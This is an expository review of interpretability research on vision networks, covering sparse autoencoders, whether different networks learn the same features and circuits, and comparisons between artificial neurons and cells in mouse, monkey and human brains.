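Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers can train networks that don't use it, find the feature directions in a trained network, or combine the two. Sparse autoencoders take the second approach. They don't affect the network's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for.

Gorton used them on InceptionV1's early layers and on mixed5b, the network's last Inception module. According to Bozoukov, Gorton extracted interpretable features from polysemantic neurons there and found a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. Polysemantic neurons had limited the original project's work on circuits in the later layers.

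*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the largest study of this kind in vision, covers newer networks called vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly pass information between them. Kim and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of three of these networks: ViT, a classifier trained on labels; CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and DINOv2, which learned without labels. They described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

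They also rated neurons and features without knowing which was which, and had 16 people from outside the field do the same. Both groups found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. As in InceptionV1, the early layers had features for colours and lines, and the later ones for objects. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the narrow space between two objects.

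Kim and colleagues then tested circuits. They selected the neurons or features that seemed most important for an image's class, replaced the rest with typical values, and measured how much of the network's behaviour remained:

`faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))`

Here m is the score for the image's class compared with the average class, C is the selected circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. The results, averaged over circuits of different sizes and 1,500 images, were:

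| Network | Random features | Selected neurons | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 30.2% | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 32.4% | 82.3% |

This is a stronger test than any in the original thread because it measures how well a circuit accounts for the network's output on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues also found that removing selected features in one layer reduced the activity of selected features in later layers by 54 to 55 per cent on average, so the connections do affect later features.

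The advantage over neurons probably does not fully carry over to InceptionV1. Kim and colleagues worked on the residual stream, the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its output. No ReLU acts on its individual dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues gave it as an example of a representation whose individual dimensions have no special reason to be meaningful. InceptionV1's neurons are a much stronger starting point than those dimensions.

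### Doubts about what the autoencoders find

It is hard to measure how pure a feature is. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a training method that puts more weight on reconstructing the dimensions that are already pure. The method improved the features of a small image network by one common measure, the share of the images that activate a feature most strongly that belong to the same class. But even a pure curve detector would score badly on this measure, because clocks, cups and wheels all contain curves. The network had also been trained in a way that encourages pure dimensions, so the gain might be smaller in an ordinary one.

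Another measure uses a second network to calculate how similar a feature's images are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out that the result depends on the choice of network. In CLIP's representation, images had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, so even unrelated photographs can score as fairly similar. The paper instead proposes a measure based on the features' own activity, and tests whether deleting features has the expected effect.

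As Olah pointed out for dataset examples, the images that activate a feature most strongly may share something that does not cause the response, so labels based on them can be wrong. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) therefore changes a feature's activity inside the vision network and uses a language model to describe the effect. Feature visualization served the same purpose in the Circuits thread, but a person described the result.

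Broader criticism came from a Google DeepMind team that had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders for language models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the autoencoders to detect harmful requests. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity was nearly perfect, even on new types of request. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the direct classifier on new types of request. A classifier trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

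Smith and colleagues gave this research a lower priority without abandoning it, and still found the features useful for spotting flaws in their data. They doubted that autoencoders find a network's true concepts, and were unsure whether a definitive set exists. The doubt applies to vision too, although their experiments did not involve images and detecting harmful requests is very different from explaining how a network recognises a dog. The first claim of "Zoom In" was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and if different autoencoders divide the same activity into different features, it is harder to say which are fundamental.

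A feature may also need more than one direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that researchers have found meaningful features with more complicated shapes, such as those Fel and colleagues found for curves. It argues that sparse methods can still recover the local structure of these features, so the directions remain useful even where each is only part of a feature.

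Smith and colleagues chose a practical task partly because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder's results against. For InceptionV1, the car circuit could provide a small check of this kind. The pure car neuron in mixed4c shows where the car signal enters the next layer, so an autoencoder trained on mixed4d should find a car feature spread over the dog neurons, with strong weights from that neuron. Bozoukov trained an autoencoder on mixed4d but doesn't mention cars in his paper.

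## Whether other networks learn the same features

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe what would establish universality, their claim that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. Researchers would first have to characterise several features in detail, then show that the same features form in many models. A high correlation between two neurons would not prove that they detect the same feature, because a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. To extend the result to circuits, researchers would have to find matching features over several layers of several models and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

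Olah and colleagues called the thread's own evidence anecdotal because it fell well short of this. They had seen a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in AlexNet, VGG19, InceptionV3 and residual networks, whose blocks each add their output to a running total. The features also formed in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. They suspected that universality was true but did not know whether these features were typical.

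In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues wrote that every vision model they had explored in detail contained curve neurons. Many models, including some trained on Places365, also seemed to show combing, the unexplained preference for small lines at right angles to the curve. Combing may be better evidence that networks learn the same features than curve detection is. Two networks could both detect curves because curves are common and simple, but combing has no obvious purpose, so its recurrence suggests that the networks build their detectors in a similar way.

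Cammarata and colleagues planned three articles on curves, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a more thorough comparison of models. Distill's index still describes *Curve Detectors* as the first of three, but the comparison is not among the nine articles it lists. The study of high-low frequency detectors compared circuits in InceptionV1 and three other networks, which is the closest the thread came to the test Olah and colleagues had described.

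### Same information, same features or same circuits

"Universality" can mean that two networks hold the same information in a layer, that they store it as the same features, or that they also connect those features with the same weights. These can come apart. Suppose one network has a neuron for curves, with activity c, and another for fur, with activity f. A second network has two neurons that mix them (leaving out the ReLU):

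`n₁ = (c + f) / √2,  n₂ = (f − c) / √2`

The second network holds the same information, because a later layer can recover the curve signal as `c = (n₁ − n₂) / √2`. But neither of its neurons detects only curves. If c and f are uncorrelated and have equal variance, n₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with each. Someone who matched neurons by correlation might therefore mistake this mixture for a second curve detector.

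*Zoom In* defined features as directions, so the second network has a curve feature even though it has no neuron dedicated to curves. But if any direction can count as a feature, two layers that are rotated copies of each other automatically share all their features, and the claim about features adds nothing to the claim about information. The claim about features needs a rule for which directions count, such as alignment with single neurons or selection by a sparse autoencoder.

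### Matching neurons between networks

Five years before the thread, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting weights for *Convergent Learning* (2015). They used AlexNet's design but removed its division into two halves, so that any grouping of neurons would arise from training. The networks' first guesses on ImageNet were correct 58.65 to 58.84 per cent of the time. For each neuron in one network, the researchers looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activity was most correlated with it across every position in the validation photographs.

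| Layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

The best pairs in the first three layers were nearly perfect matches. But even in conv1, where researchers expect to find edge and colour detectors, about a sixth of the neurons had no good counterpart. Using correlation to compare neurons probably doesn't explain this, since a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave similar results.

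Neuron families may explain some of the weak matches between networks. If a second network had ten curve detectors at angles halfway between those of InceptionV1, pairing the neurons one to one would produce mediocre correlations, even though both networks would contain the whole family. Li and colleagues suggested a related possibility, that one network might represent human faces with six neurons and another with five, leaving one neuron without a partner.

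Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons gave a good prediction in conv1, and 2.5 in conv2. They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks cover the same subspaces, but the individual neurons within those groups differ. In conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they did not fully understand.

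Their experiment supports the idea that different networks share information in their first two layers, but it doesn't settle whether they do in deeper layers. Engineers also routinely reuse a network trained for one task as the basis for another, which is practical evidence for shared information. But this reuse only requires the layers to contain useful information in some form, so we can infer little from it about whether the neurons match.

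In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) searched for matches between networks that differ much more. Their eight models included a classifier trained on labels, three networks that learned from unlabelled images, one that learned from captions, and three that generate images. They had a generator produce 1,600 images, ran these through the other networks, and compared maps of where each neuron responded. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five best matches. A neuron in the generator counted as a shared concept only if it had a partner in every network in the comparison. After the researchers grouped near-duplicates, about 50 concepts typically remained. For images of the ImageNet class "tench", a fish that people often hold up for the camera, these included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours and shading.

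Dravid and colleagues also used the generator to distinguish a feature from its correlates. They searched for images that reproduced a single pair's activity and found that one concept was the colour red rather than hats. They then used the matched neurons to guide a generator as it reconstructed 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The average score on a standard measure of pixel accuracy rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, so the matches carry some information about the image.

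Fifty concepts are still few for networks with thousands of neurons. The matching rule also ranks candidates without setting a minimum correlation, so a weakly correlated pair can qualify if the alternatives are worse. The fur and dog-body detectors that worried Olah and colleagues could still be matched with each other, because both respond in the same part of the image.

More recently, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applied the idea to vision transformers of four sizes. It pairs neurons in DiT, which generates images, with neurons in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and shows the images that activate each pair most. These qualitative examples indicate that matches exist at every size, but they don't measure how common matches are. The earlier work by Kim and colleagues also found curve features in vision transformers, so the thread's best-known feature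 is not confined to convolutional networks.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues measured the frequency of matches more directly in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers correlated every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other versions. This is far below the share of good matches in the early layers of Li's networks, but the criteria and the kind of network both differ.

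The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. The Circuits thread compared features that its researchers already understood. If interpretable neurons are also the most likely to recur, such a comparison will overstate how much two networks have in common.

Even a small share of neurons could still contribute much to a model's predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80 per cent of them remained universal at later stages. Removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions, and removing those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect. How much of this effect is due to universality depends on how much the predictions would worsen if the same number of other neurons were removed.

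All of these searches can miss a feature that a network spreads over several neurons. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this by training a single autoencoder on several networks. It describes an input with one shared list of concept strengths Z, from which a separate decoder for each network j has to reconstruct that network's activity:

`A⁽ʲ⁾ ≈ Z D⁽ʲ⁾`

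Each row of `D⁽ʲ⁾` is the direction that represents one concept in network j, so the method has a rule for which directions count as features. But because it is built to find shared features, it will tend to describe the networks in common terms where it can. A fair test would compare its reconstructions with those of separate autoencoders of the same size, which could learn concepts that only one network uses.

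Networks therefore seem to share some features, including some beyond the edge detectors of the first layer. The results don't support the stronger idea that two networks learn all the same features, at least when researchers compare them neuron by neuron.

### How networks arrange their features

Networks might also resemble each other in how they organise features within a layer. The thread's last two articles looked at such larger structures.

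AlexNet's designers split its early layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. Black-and-white edge detectors formed in one branch and detectors for broad areas of colour in the other. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues reported that the same division appears consistently when AlexNet is retrained, when other architectures have their first few layers split in two, and when the training photographs come from Places instead of ImageNet.

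They found the same kind of sorting deeper in InceptionV1, where the 5×5 branch is the smallest in each module. All nine mixed3a neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in this branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If the nine had landed at random, the probability would be

`(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹`

In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. Voss and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. That estimate strictly holds only if the researchers chose the categories before looking at the branches, and they noticed the pattern first. But the probability is so low that the order of these steps can hardly explain the result.

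A better alternative explanation is that the 5×5 branch has larger patches of weights, which might suit certain features. Voss and colleagues replied that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with similar features at the same scale, yet the 5×5 branch specialises in colour in one and curves in the other, a difference that patch size alone doesn't predict. In AlexNet's later layers, though, the specialisation was so subtle that they could not be sure it was more than noise.

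Voss and colleagues suspected that branches only expose a division that ordinary networks already have. To test this, they studied the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, where the network has no branches. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of these weights to see which neurons connect to similar neurons in the next layer. The main pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate neurons by frequency. Both appeared whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places365. This suggested that a network with more branches would also sort its neurons by frequency, and a small model with four branches seemed to do so.

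This is some of the thread's most useful evidence for universality, because it concerns connections as well as features and led to a prediction. It covers only the first two layers, though. (Distill published a comment by two neuroscientists, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, alongside the article, so at least one piece of the expert commentary planned for the thread did appear.)

The other structure is weight banding, a pattern of horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer. Ludwig Schubert found it by accident and thought it was a bug. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) reported the stripes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet. The weights vary with vertical position but hardly at all with horizontal position. The researchers hypothesized that the stripes preserve information about where things are in the image before the network's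 pooling steps discard it. AlexNet connects its last convolutional layer directly to a layer that can treat every position differently, so it has less need for them.

They tested this on a simplified network that reliably produced stripes:

| Change | Result in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| Rotate all training images by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes |
| Remove the final averaging over positions | No stripes |
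| Average over horizontal positions only | No stripes, but clear ones in the layer before |

The researchers had not expected the stripes to move to the layer before. They then repeated the other two experiments on the three standard networks. Rotating the images turned the stripes in all three. Removing the final pooling step eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so the explanation is incomplete.

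These experiments changed the conditions and checked whether the structure changed too, which the thread's comparisons of neurons did not do. They suggest that such patterns recur because the networks have similar architectures and learn from similar, mostly upright photographs. If so, universality should weaken as the architecture or the data changes.

### Whether the training data must be varied

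In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues studied a network that learned from something narrower than the varied photographs in ImageNet and Places365. It had learned to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character avoids obstacles and collects a coin. They found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, but the other layers were much harder to interpret.

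They checked their interpretation by editing the weights to blind the network to buzzsaws. The edited network failed 12.76 per cent of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37 per cent before the edit, while other failures hardly changed. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the original network hit them in 32.20 per cent of levels, so the edited network must have had some other way to detect them.

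CoinRun levels differ only in the layout of their objects, and the interpretable layer detected objects. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. A network trained on only a few game levels can memorise them instead of learning features that work on others.

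To test the idea, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated how interpretable eight features of each network were. For each number of levels, the table gives the two networks' average success on new levels and the average and range of the four sets of ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
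|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed obvious. Hilton and colleagues called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

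One of their experiments also counted against a simple version of it. Feature visualization produced only featureless clouds of colour for this network beyond its first layer. Giving the game randomly generated graphics did not help, perhaps because a network can still solve CoinRun with crude visual shortcuts. The variety may have to be of a kind that the network must handle to solve the task.

If the hypothesis is right, curve detectors recur partly because the networks in the thread all learned from varied photographs. Networks trained on narrow data might share fewer features, since each could memorise its data differently.

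### One algorithm with different parts

Nobody has a complete list of a vision network's features and circuits, so it is hard to tell how many of them another network shares. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, avoided this problem by using tasks simple enough to work out the whole solution. Their networks learned to combine two operations into one. For example, a network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

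The researchers' proposed algorithm represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and checks which answer fits the product best. Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is an easy case, because the matrices are just rotations. A network can represent the hour a as a rotation by 30 × k × a degrees, for some whole number k, and score each possible answer c as

`score(c) = 2 cos(30° × k × (a + b − c))`

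For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2 o'clock, gets the maximum score of 2 whether k is 1 or 5. 3 o'clock, which is wrong, gets 1.73 if k is 1 and −1.73 if k is 5. Two networks could therefore use the same algorithm and give the same answers with different values of k. The researchers would call these different features, and the weights that handle them different circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven families of operations, with four random starting points each. They concluded that every network used their algorithm. In the network they examined most closely, removing the main component of the matrix product raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts that the algorithm treats as noise did not raise it.

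But the networks did not all learn the same matrices. The researchers trained 50 networks on the reorderings of five objects, varying only the random starting point. Most learned two of the six possible sets of matrices, usually the same two, but some learned other sets or more than two. None learned the set with the largest matrices. The researchers had expected networks to learn simpler sets more often, but found only a loose tendency to do so. Transformers also learned fewer sets than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

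Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they learn the same features and circuits. Their tasks have several equally correct solutions, so the solutions networks learn may be more arbitrary than those they learn from photographs. The researchers left open whether the result applies to larger models and practical tasks.

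In vision, the evidence for shared circuits is much thinner than the evidence for shared features. The evidence for shared circuits consists mainly of the high-low frequency circuits in a few classifiers and the division between colour and black-and-white in the first two layers. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that *Zoom In* had "demonstrated" universality in image models and shown that the circuits were analogous, which is more than Olah and colleagues had claimed.

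The toy networks suggest a modest version of the periodic table that Olah and colleagues imagined. There could be a fixed list of possible features, with each network learning only some of them. Someone who understood the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 would then know what to look for in another classifier, but would still have to check whether it had learned separate pathways for left- and right-facing heads.

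## Comparisons with the brain and neuroscientists' responses

Olah and colleagues suggested in *Zoom In* that if separately trained networks learn some of the same features, brains might have them too. They had taken several of their methods from research on animal vision, which made the comparison easier.

Physiologists often study a visual neuron by recording its activity while an animal looks at bars or gratings, then plotting a tuning curve. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used such stimuli to distinguish two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. A simple cell responds to an edge only if its light and dark sides are in the right places, while a complex cell still responds when the edge shifts. The edge detectors in InceptionV1 change in a similar way between conv2d0 and conv2d1, where they stop depending on the exact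 position of the edge.

Olah and colleagues called dataset examples, artificial images and tuning curves classic methods of visual neuroscience, but in 2019 Brian Wandell, a vision scientist at Stanford, had criticised them for not using tuning curves. He also stressed the importance of families of neurons. They later wrote that his advice had made their work much stronger. Their joint tuning curve for the ten curve detectors applies the method to a family of neurons.

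The Circuits researchers also thanked other neuroscientists for pointing out weaknesses in their methods, and Sophia Sanborn and Nick Barry for discussing possible connections with neuroscience. They took the idea of a circuit motif, a recurring pattern of connections, from systems biology. Their examples included equivariance and "unioning over cases".

Neuroscientists have grouped mouse neurons in a similar way. *Rotation-equivariant predictive modeling reveals the functional organization of primary visual cortex* describes a model of mouse V1 that can sort neurons by function regardless of their preferred angle. By that criterion, all ten curve detectors would belong to one type.

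### What is easier in an artificial network

Olah's short note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) listed six advantages of studying artificial networks. He began it by admitting that he knew little about neuroscience.

| | Artificial network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise | Some neurons, for a limited number of images |
| Connections | Every weight | At best a map of which neurons connect, without the weights |
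| Distinct neurons | About 1,000 in InceptionV1's early layers | About 150 million in human V1 |
| Finding causes | Optimize an image for the neuron itself | Optimize an image for a network that imitates the neuron |
| Intervening | Remove any neuron or edit any weight | Switch neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) |
| Repeating work | Everyone can study the same neuron | Each brain differs, and researchers soon lose access to a neuron |

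He added a bonus, which was that the work doesn't require harming animals. (He also thought researchers should ask at what point artificial networks might deserve moral consideration themselves.)

The number of distinct neurons is small because of convolution, which Olah wrote often reduces the count in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. In InceptionV1, only the first layer, with 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, reaches that factor. The first five layers together have about 2.18 million values per image and 1,056 channels, so the average reduction is a factor of about 2,000, which is still enough for a small group to look at every neuron.

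As examples of interventions, Olah mentioned an experiment that removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons. He also wrote that Cammarata and colleagues had inserted their hand-written curve circuit into a model, but he did not report the result.

Researchers who study the same artificial network can all work on the same neuron, whereas a physiologist who finds an interesting cell can't give it to another laboratory. Olah and his collaborators all knew that 4c:447 was a car detector, so they could use it as a starting point for work on its neighbours.

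### Curved boundaries in monkey cortex

The curve detectors have a plausible counterpart in V4, an intermediate area of the primate visual cortex. Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor (2001) recorded from V4 cells in macaques while showing them several hundred simple closed shapes that combined bulges, dents and corners in different arrangements. Many cells responded to a particular curvature at a particular place on the outline, such as a sharp bulge at the upper right, and the rest of the shape had little effect on their response.

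A simple model of such a cell gives each piece of the outline a curvature c and an angular position φ, measured from the centre of the shape. The predicted response depends on the piece that fits best:

`R = k · max_j exp(−(c_j − c₀)² / 2σ_c² − (φ_j − φ₀)² / 2σ_φ²)`

Here c₀ and φ₀ are the cell's preferred curvature and position, the two σ values measure how tolerant it is, and k sets the strength of the response.

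The V4 model describes something slightly different from what a curve detector in InceptionV1 does. An arch-shaped edge can be the bulging top of one object or the upper edge of a dent in the underside of another. The V4 model distinguishes these cases because they differ in both curvature and position on the shape. The tests of the ten neurons in mixed3b varied a curve's orientation but not its place on a larger object, so they don't show whether the neurons make this distinction.

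Dean Pospisil, Pasupathy and Wyeth Bair tested the comparison in *"Artiphysiology" reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network trained for image classification* (2018), two years before "Zoom In". They studied AlexNet's units as a physiologist would study cells, using the shapes from the V4 experiments. Many units were selective for the curvature of a boundary and kept that preference when the shape moved. The best were nearly as selective as exemplary V4 cells. The photographs that most excited some of these units, particularly in the middle layers, also suggested a preference for object boundaries.

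This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two sets of pictures, because the stimuli are identical. But they are plain silhouettes, so a fit to the model shows only that a unit and a cell respond similarly to these shapes. It doesn't show that they respond similarly to photographs, or that their inputs combine edges and lines in the same way.

The Circuits researchers pointed to one other similarity, between the combing in the curve detectors' feature visualizations and an image that excited a cell in macaque V4. Another team had used a method like feature visualization on the cell and found that one of the images that most excited it was a circular shape with lines sticking out. The Circuits researchers called this weak evidence, and it comes from one cell.

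### Two-part cells in the mouse

Physiologists already knew of cells tuned to curvature, so curve detectors could not test whether artificial networks can predict something new about brains. Olah and colleagues wrote in "Zoom In" that finding a previously unknown feature in an artificial network and then in an animal would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. They proposed high-low frequency detectors as a candidate for such a feature.

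Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, reported cells with a similar division, and a longer version appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026. They had set out to learn which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact. Physiologists usually choose their stimuli in advance, for example gratings at different angles, and so find only the kinds of tolerance they thought to test. Ding and colleagues let a model choose the images instead, in four steps:

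1. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of V1 neurons.
2. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. Over 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between prediction and recording, corrected for noise, was 0.71.
3. They optimized an image x* to excite each modelled neuron as much as possible, then made 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible but kept most of the predicted response.
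4. They showed the images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons again.

If f is the model's prediction for a neuron, the third step looks for images x₁ to x₂₀ that are far apart in their pixels while satisfying

`f(x_k) ≥ 0.85 · f(x*)`

For many neurons, the 20 images had two parts. One part, which Ding and colleagues called the fixed subfield, always contained the same pattern. The other, the variable subfield, contained a texture that could shift from image to image, as if each image showed a different piece of a larger sheet.

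They then tested the division by building images to match it, or to break it, and recording the neurons' actual responses:

| Image shown to the mouse | Average response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 varied images | 75% | The most exciting image |
| Shifting texture in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% | The varied images |
| Shifting texture everywhere | 31% | The varied images |
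| Random changes to the most exciting image | 55% | The varied images |
| Most exciting image without its fixed part | 74% | The complete image |
| Most exciting image without its variable part | 33% | The complete image |

Both parts contribute, though the textured one contributes more. The researchers found similar results with electrodes, so the division is unlikely to come from their imaging method mixing up neighbouring cells. The division also remained when they accounted for eye movements.

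The connection with high-low frequency detectors is that the two parts often prefer different spatial frequencies. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about three quarters preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part. To test whether this difference helps neurons detect boundaries, Ding and colleagues took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled each bird and its background with gratings. For 99.1 per cent of the modelled neurons, the most exciting image contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in spatial frequency for 39.2 per cent of neurons, only in angle for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. By contrast, most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating without a boundary.

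Andreas Tolias, the senior author, told AZoLifeSciences in *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) that simple and complex cells respond to edges defined by brightness, while the two-part neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which help separate an object from its background.

### Was it a confirmed prediction?

Ding and colleagues drew the link with the Circuits thread themselves, but apparently not at the start. In *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2022), Ding presented an early version of the finding as a search for unknown kinds of tolerance. The 2023 preprint of Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) described a "striking resemblance" to high-low frequency detectors, and its abstract suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both brains and artificial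 networks. The published abstract omits this suggestion, and the discussion proposes only that the feature may be common to both. Sanborn, whom the Circuits researchers had thanked for her advice, was not an author of the preprint but had joined the author list by 2025.

The order of events supports the prediction. Olah and colleagues had already named the candidate in print, and the mouse experiments were not designed to find it, so the experimenters had no particular reason to choose images that would produce a match.

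However, the prediction was too vague to confirm or refute clearly, because nobody had specified which animal or brain area should have the detectors, or how similar they had to be. The mouse cells are also an imperfect match for the detectors in InceptionV1. The smooth side of a detector accepts generic low-frequency texture, whereas the fixed part of a mouse cell's receptive field requires a particular pattern. The preference for finer detail on one side is also widespread in mouse V1, while only fifteen of mixed3a's 256 neurons are high-low frequency detectors. The criteria for identifying the two differ, but the contrast makes it harder to regard the mouse cells as the same specialised family.

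The tests with gratings used the model rather than the mice, which raises a further problem. Olah had warned about this method in his note. An optimized image may include something that excites the model but that the real neuron doesn't need. Showing the images to the mice answers much of this objection for the division into two parts, but not for the preference for frequency boundaries. A further experiment could check that preference by showing the mice the filled bird outlines.

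Biologists also already knew that some cells in cats respond to texture boundaries. Ding and colleagues found the particular combination of a shifting texture with a fixed pattern, which nobody had predicted from InceptionV1.

The result supports the idea that mice and classifiers both compare fine detail with coarse detail to find boundaries, but it falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had hoped for. Mice also may not represent other animals well. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues contrast mouse V1 cells, whose preferred angle can vary across the receptive field, with the more Gabor-like cells of primates.

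The claim about shared circuits is even further from being tested. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of V1 neurons in a reconstruction of mouse brain tissue. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the sending one, by an average of 0.16 on their index of tolerance, compared with 0.14 for nearby pairs that could have connected but had not. This fits the old idea that tolerant cells combine the signals of less tolerant ones. But the 706 pairs involved only 19 sending neurons, and the researchers hope that more complete maps will show how several inputs jointly produce a two-part cell. By contrast, the Circuits researchers could read the corresponding weights for 3a:110 directly.

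### Cells for people and ideas

In March 2021, Gabriel Goh and other members of the Circuits group compared artificial neurons with brain cells now known as concept cells. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Leila Reddy and colleagues had reported in 2005 that some cells in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, respond to one particular person in many forms. They recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One cell responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

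In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues reported similar neurons in CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. One responded to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and images of the word "spider". Others responded to particular public figures, emotions or regions of the world. Unlike InceptionV1's dog-head detectors, these neurons can respond to inputs that look very different, such as a drawing of a spider and the written word.

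This ability also caused mistakes. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

The similarity to concept cells has limits. CLIP processes a written name as an image and learned from captions to connect it with a face, while a person can form such a connection through memory and experience. Goh and colleagues also noted that most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responded to Mike Pence, though more weakly, and helped represent him in combination with other neurons. Human concept cells can also respond to related concepts. One that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

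Some neuroscientists thought the comparison was worth testing. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022), Bhavin Choksi, Milad Mozafari, Rufin VanRullen and Reddy, who co-wrote the 2005 study, compared neural networks with brain scans. They found that networks trained on both images and language explained activity in the hippocampus, part of the medial temporal lobe, better than networks trained on only one of these. That makes the parallel more credible, but a brain scan averages over many thousands of cells, so it can't show whether any of them behaves like the Spider-Man neuron.

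### Single neurons or populations

Many neuroscientists doubt that single cells are the right thing to study, even when the cells' responses are easy to describe. They think the brain stores information in the joint activity of a population of cells, and that a single cell's tuning curve can be incidental.

The curve detectors themselves show why populations matter. If detector i prefers the angle θ_i and has activity a_i, a later stage can estimate the angle of a curve from the direction of the sum

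`Σ_i a_i (cos θ_i, sin θ_i)`

Suppose detectors that respond most strongly to 0 and 40 degrees have activities of 10 and 20. Their combined estimate is about 27 degrees, whereas using only the more active neuron would give 40.

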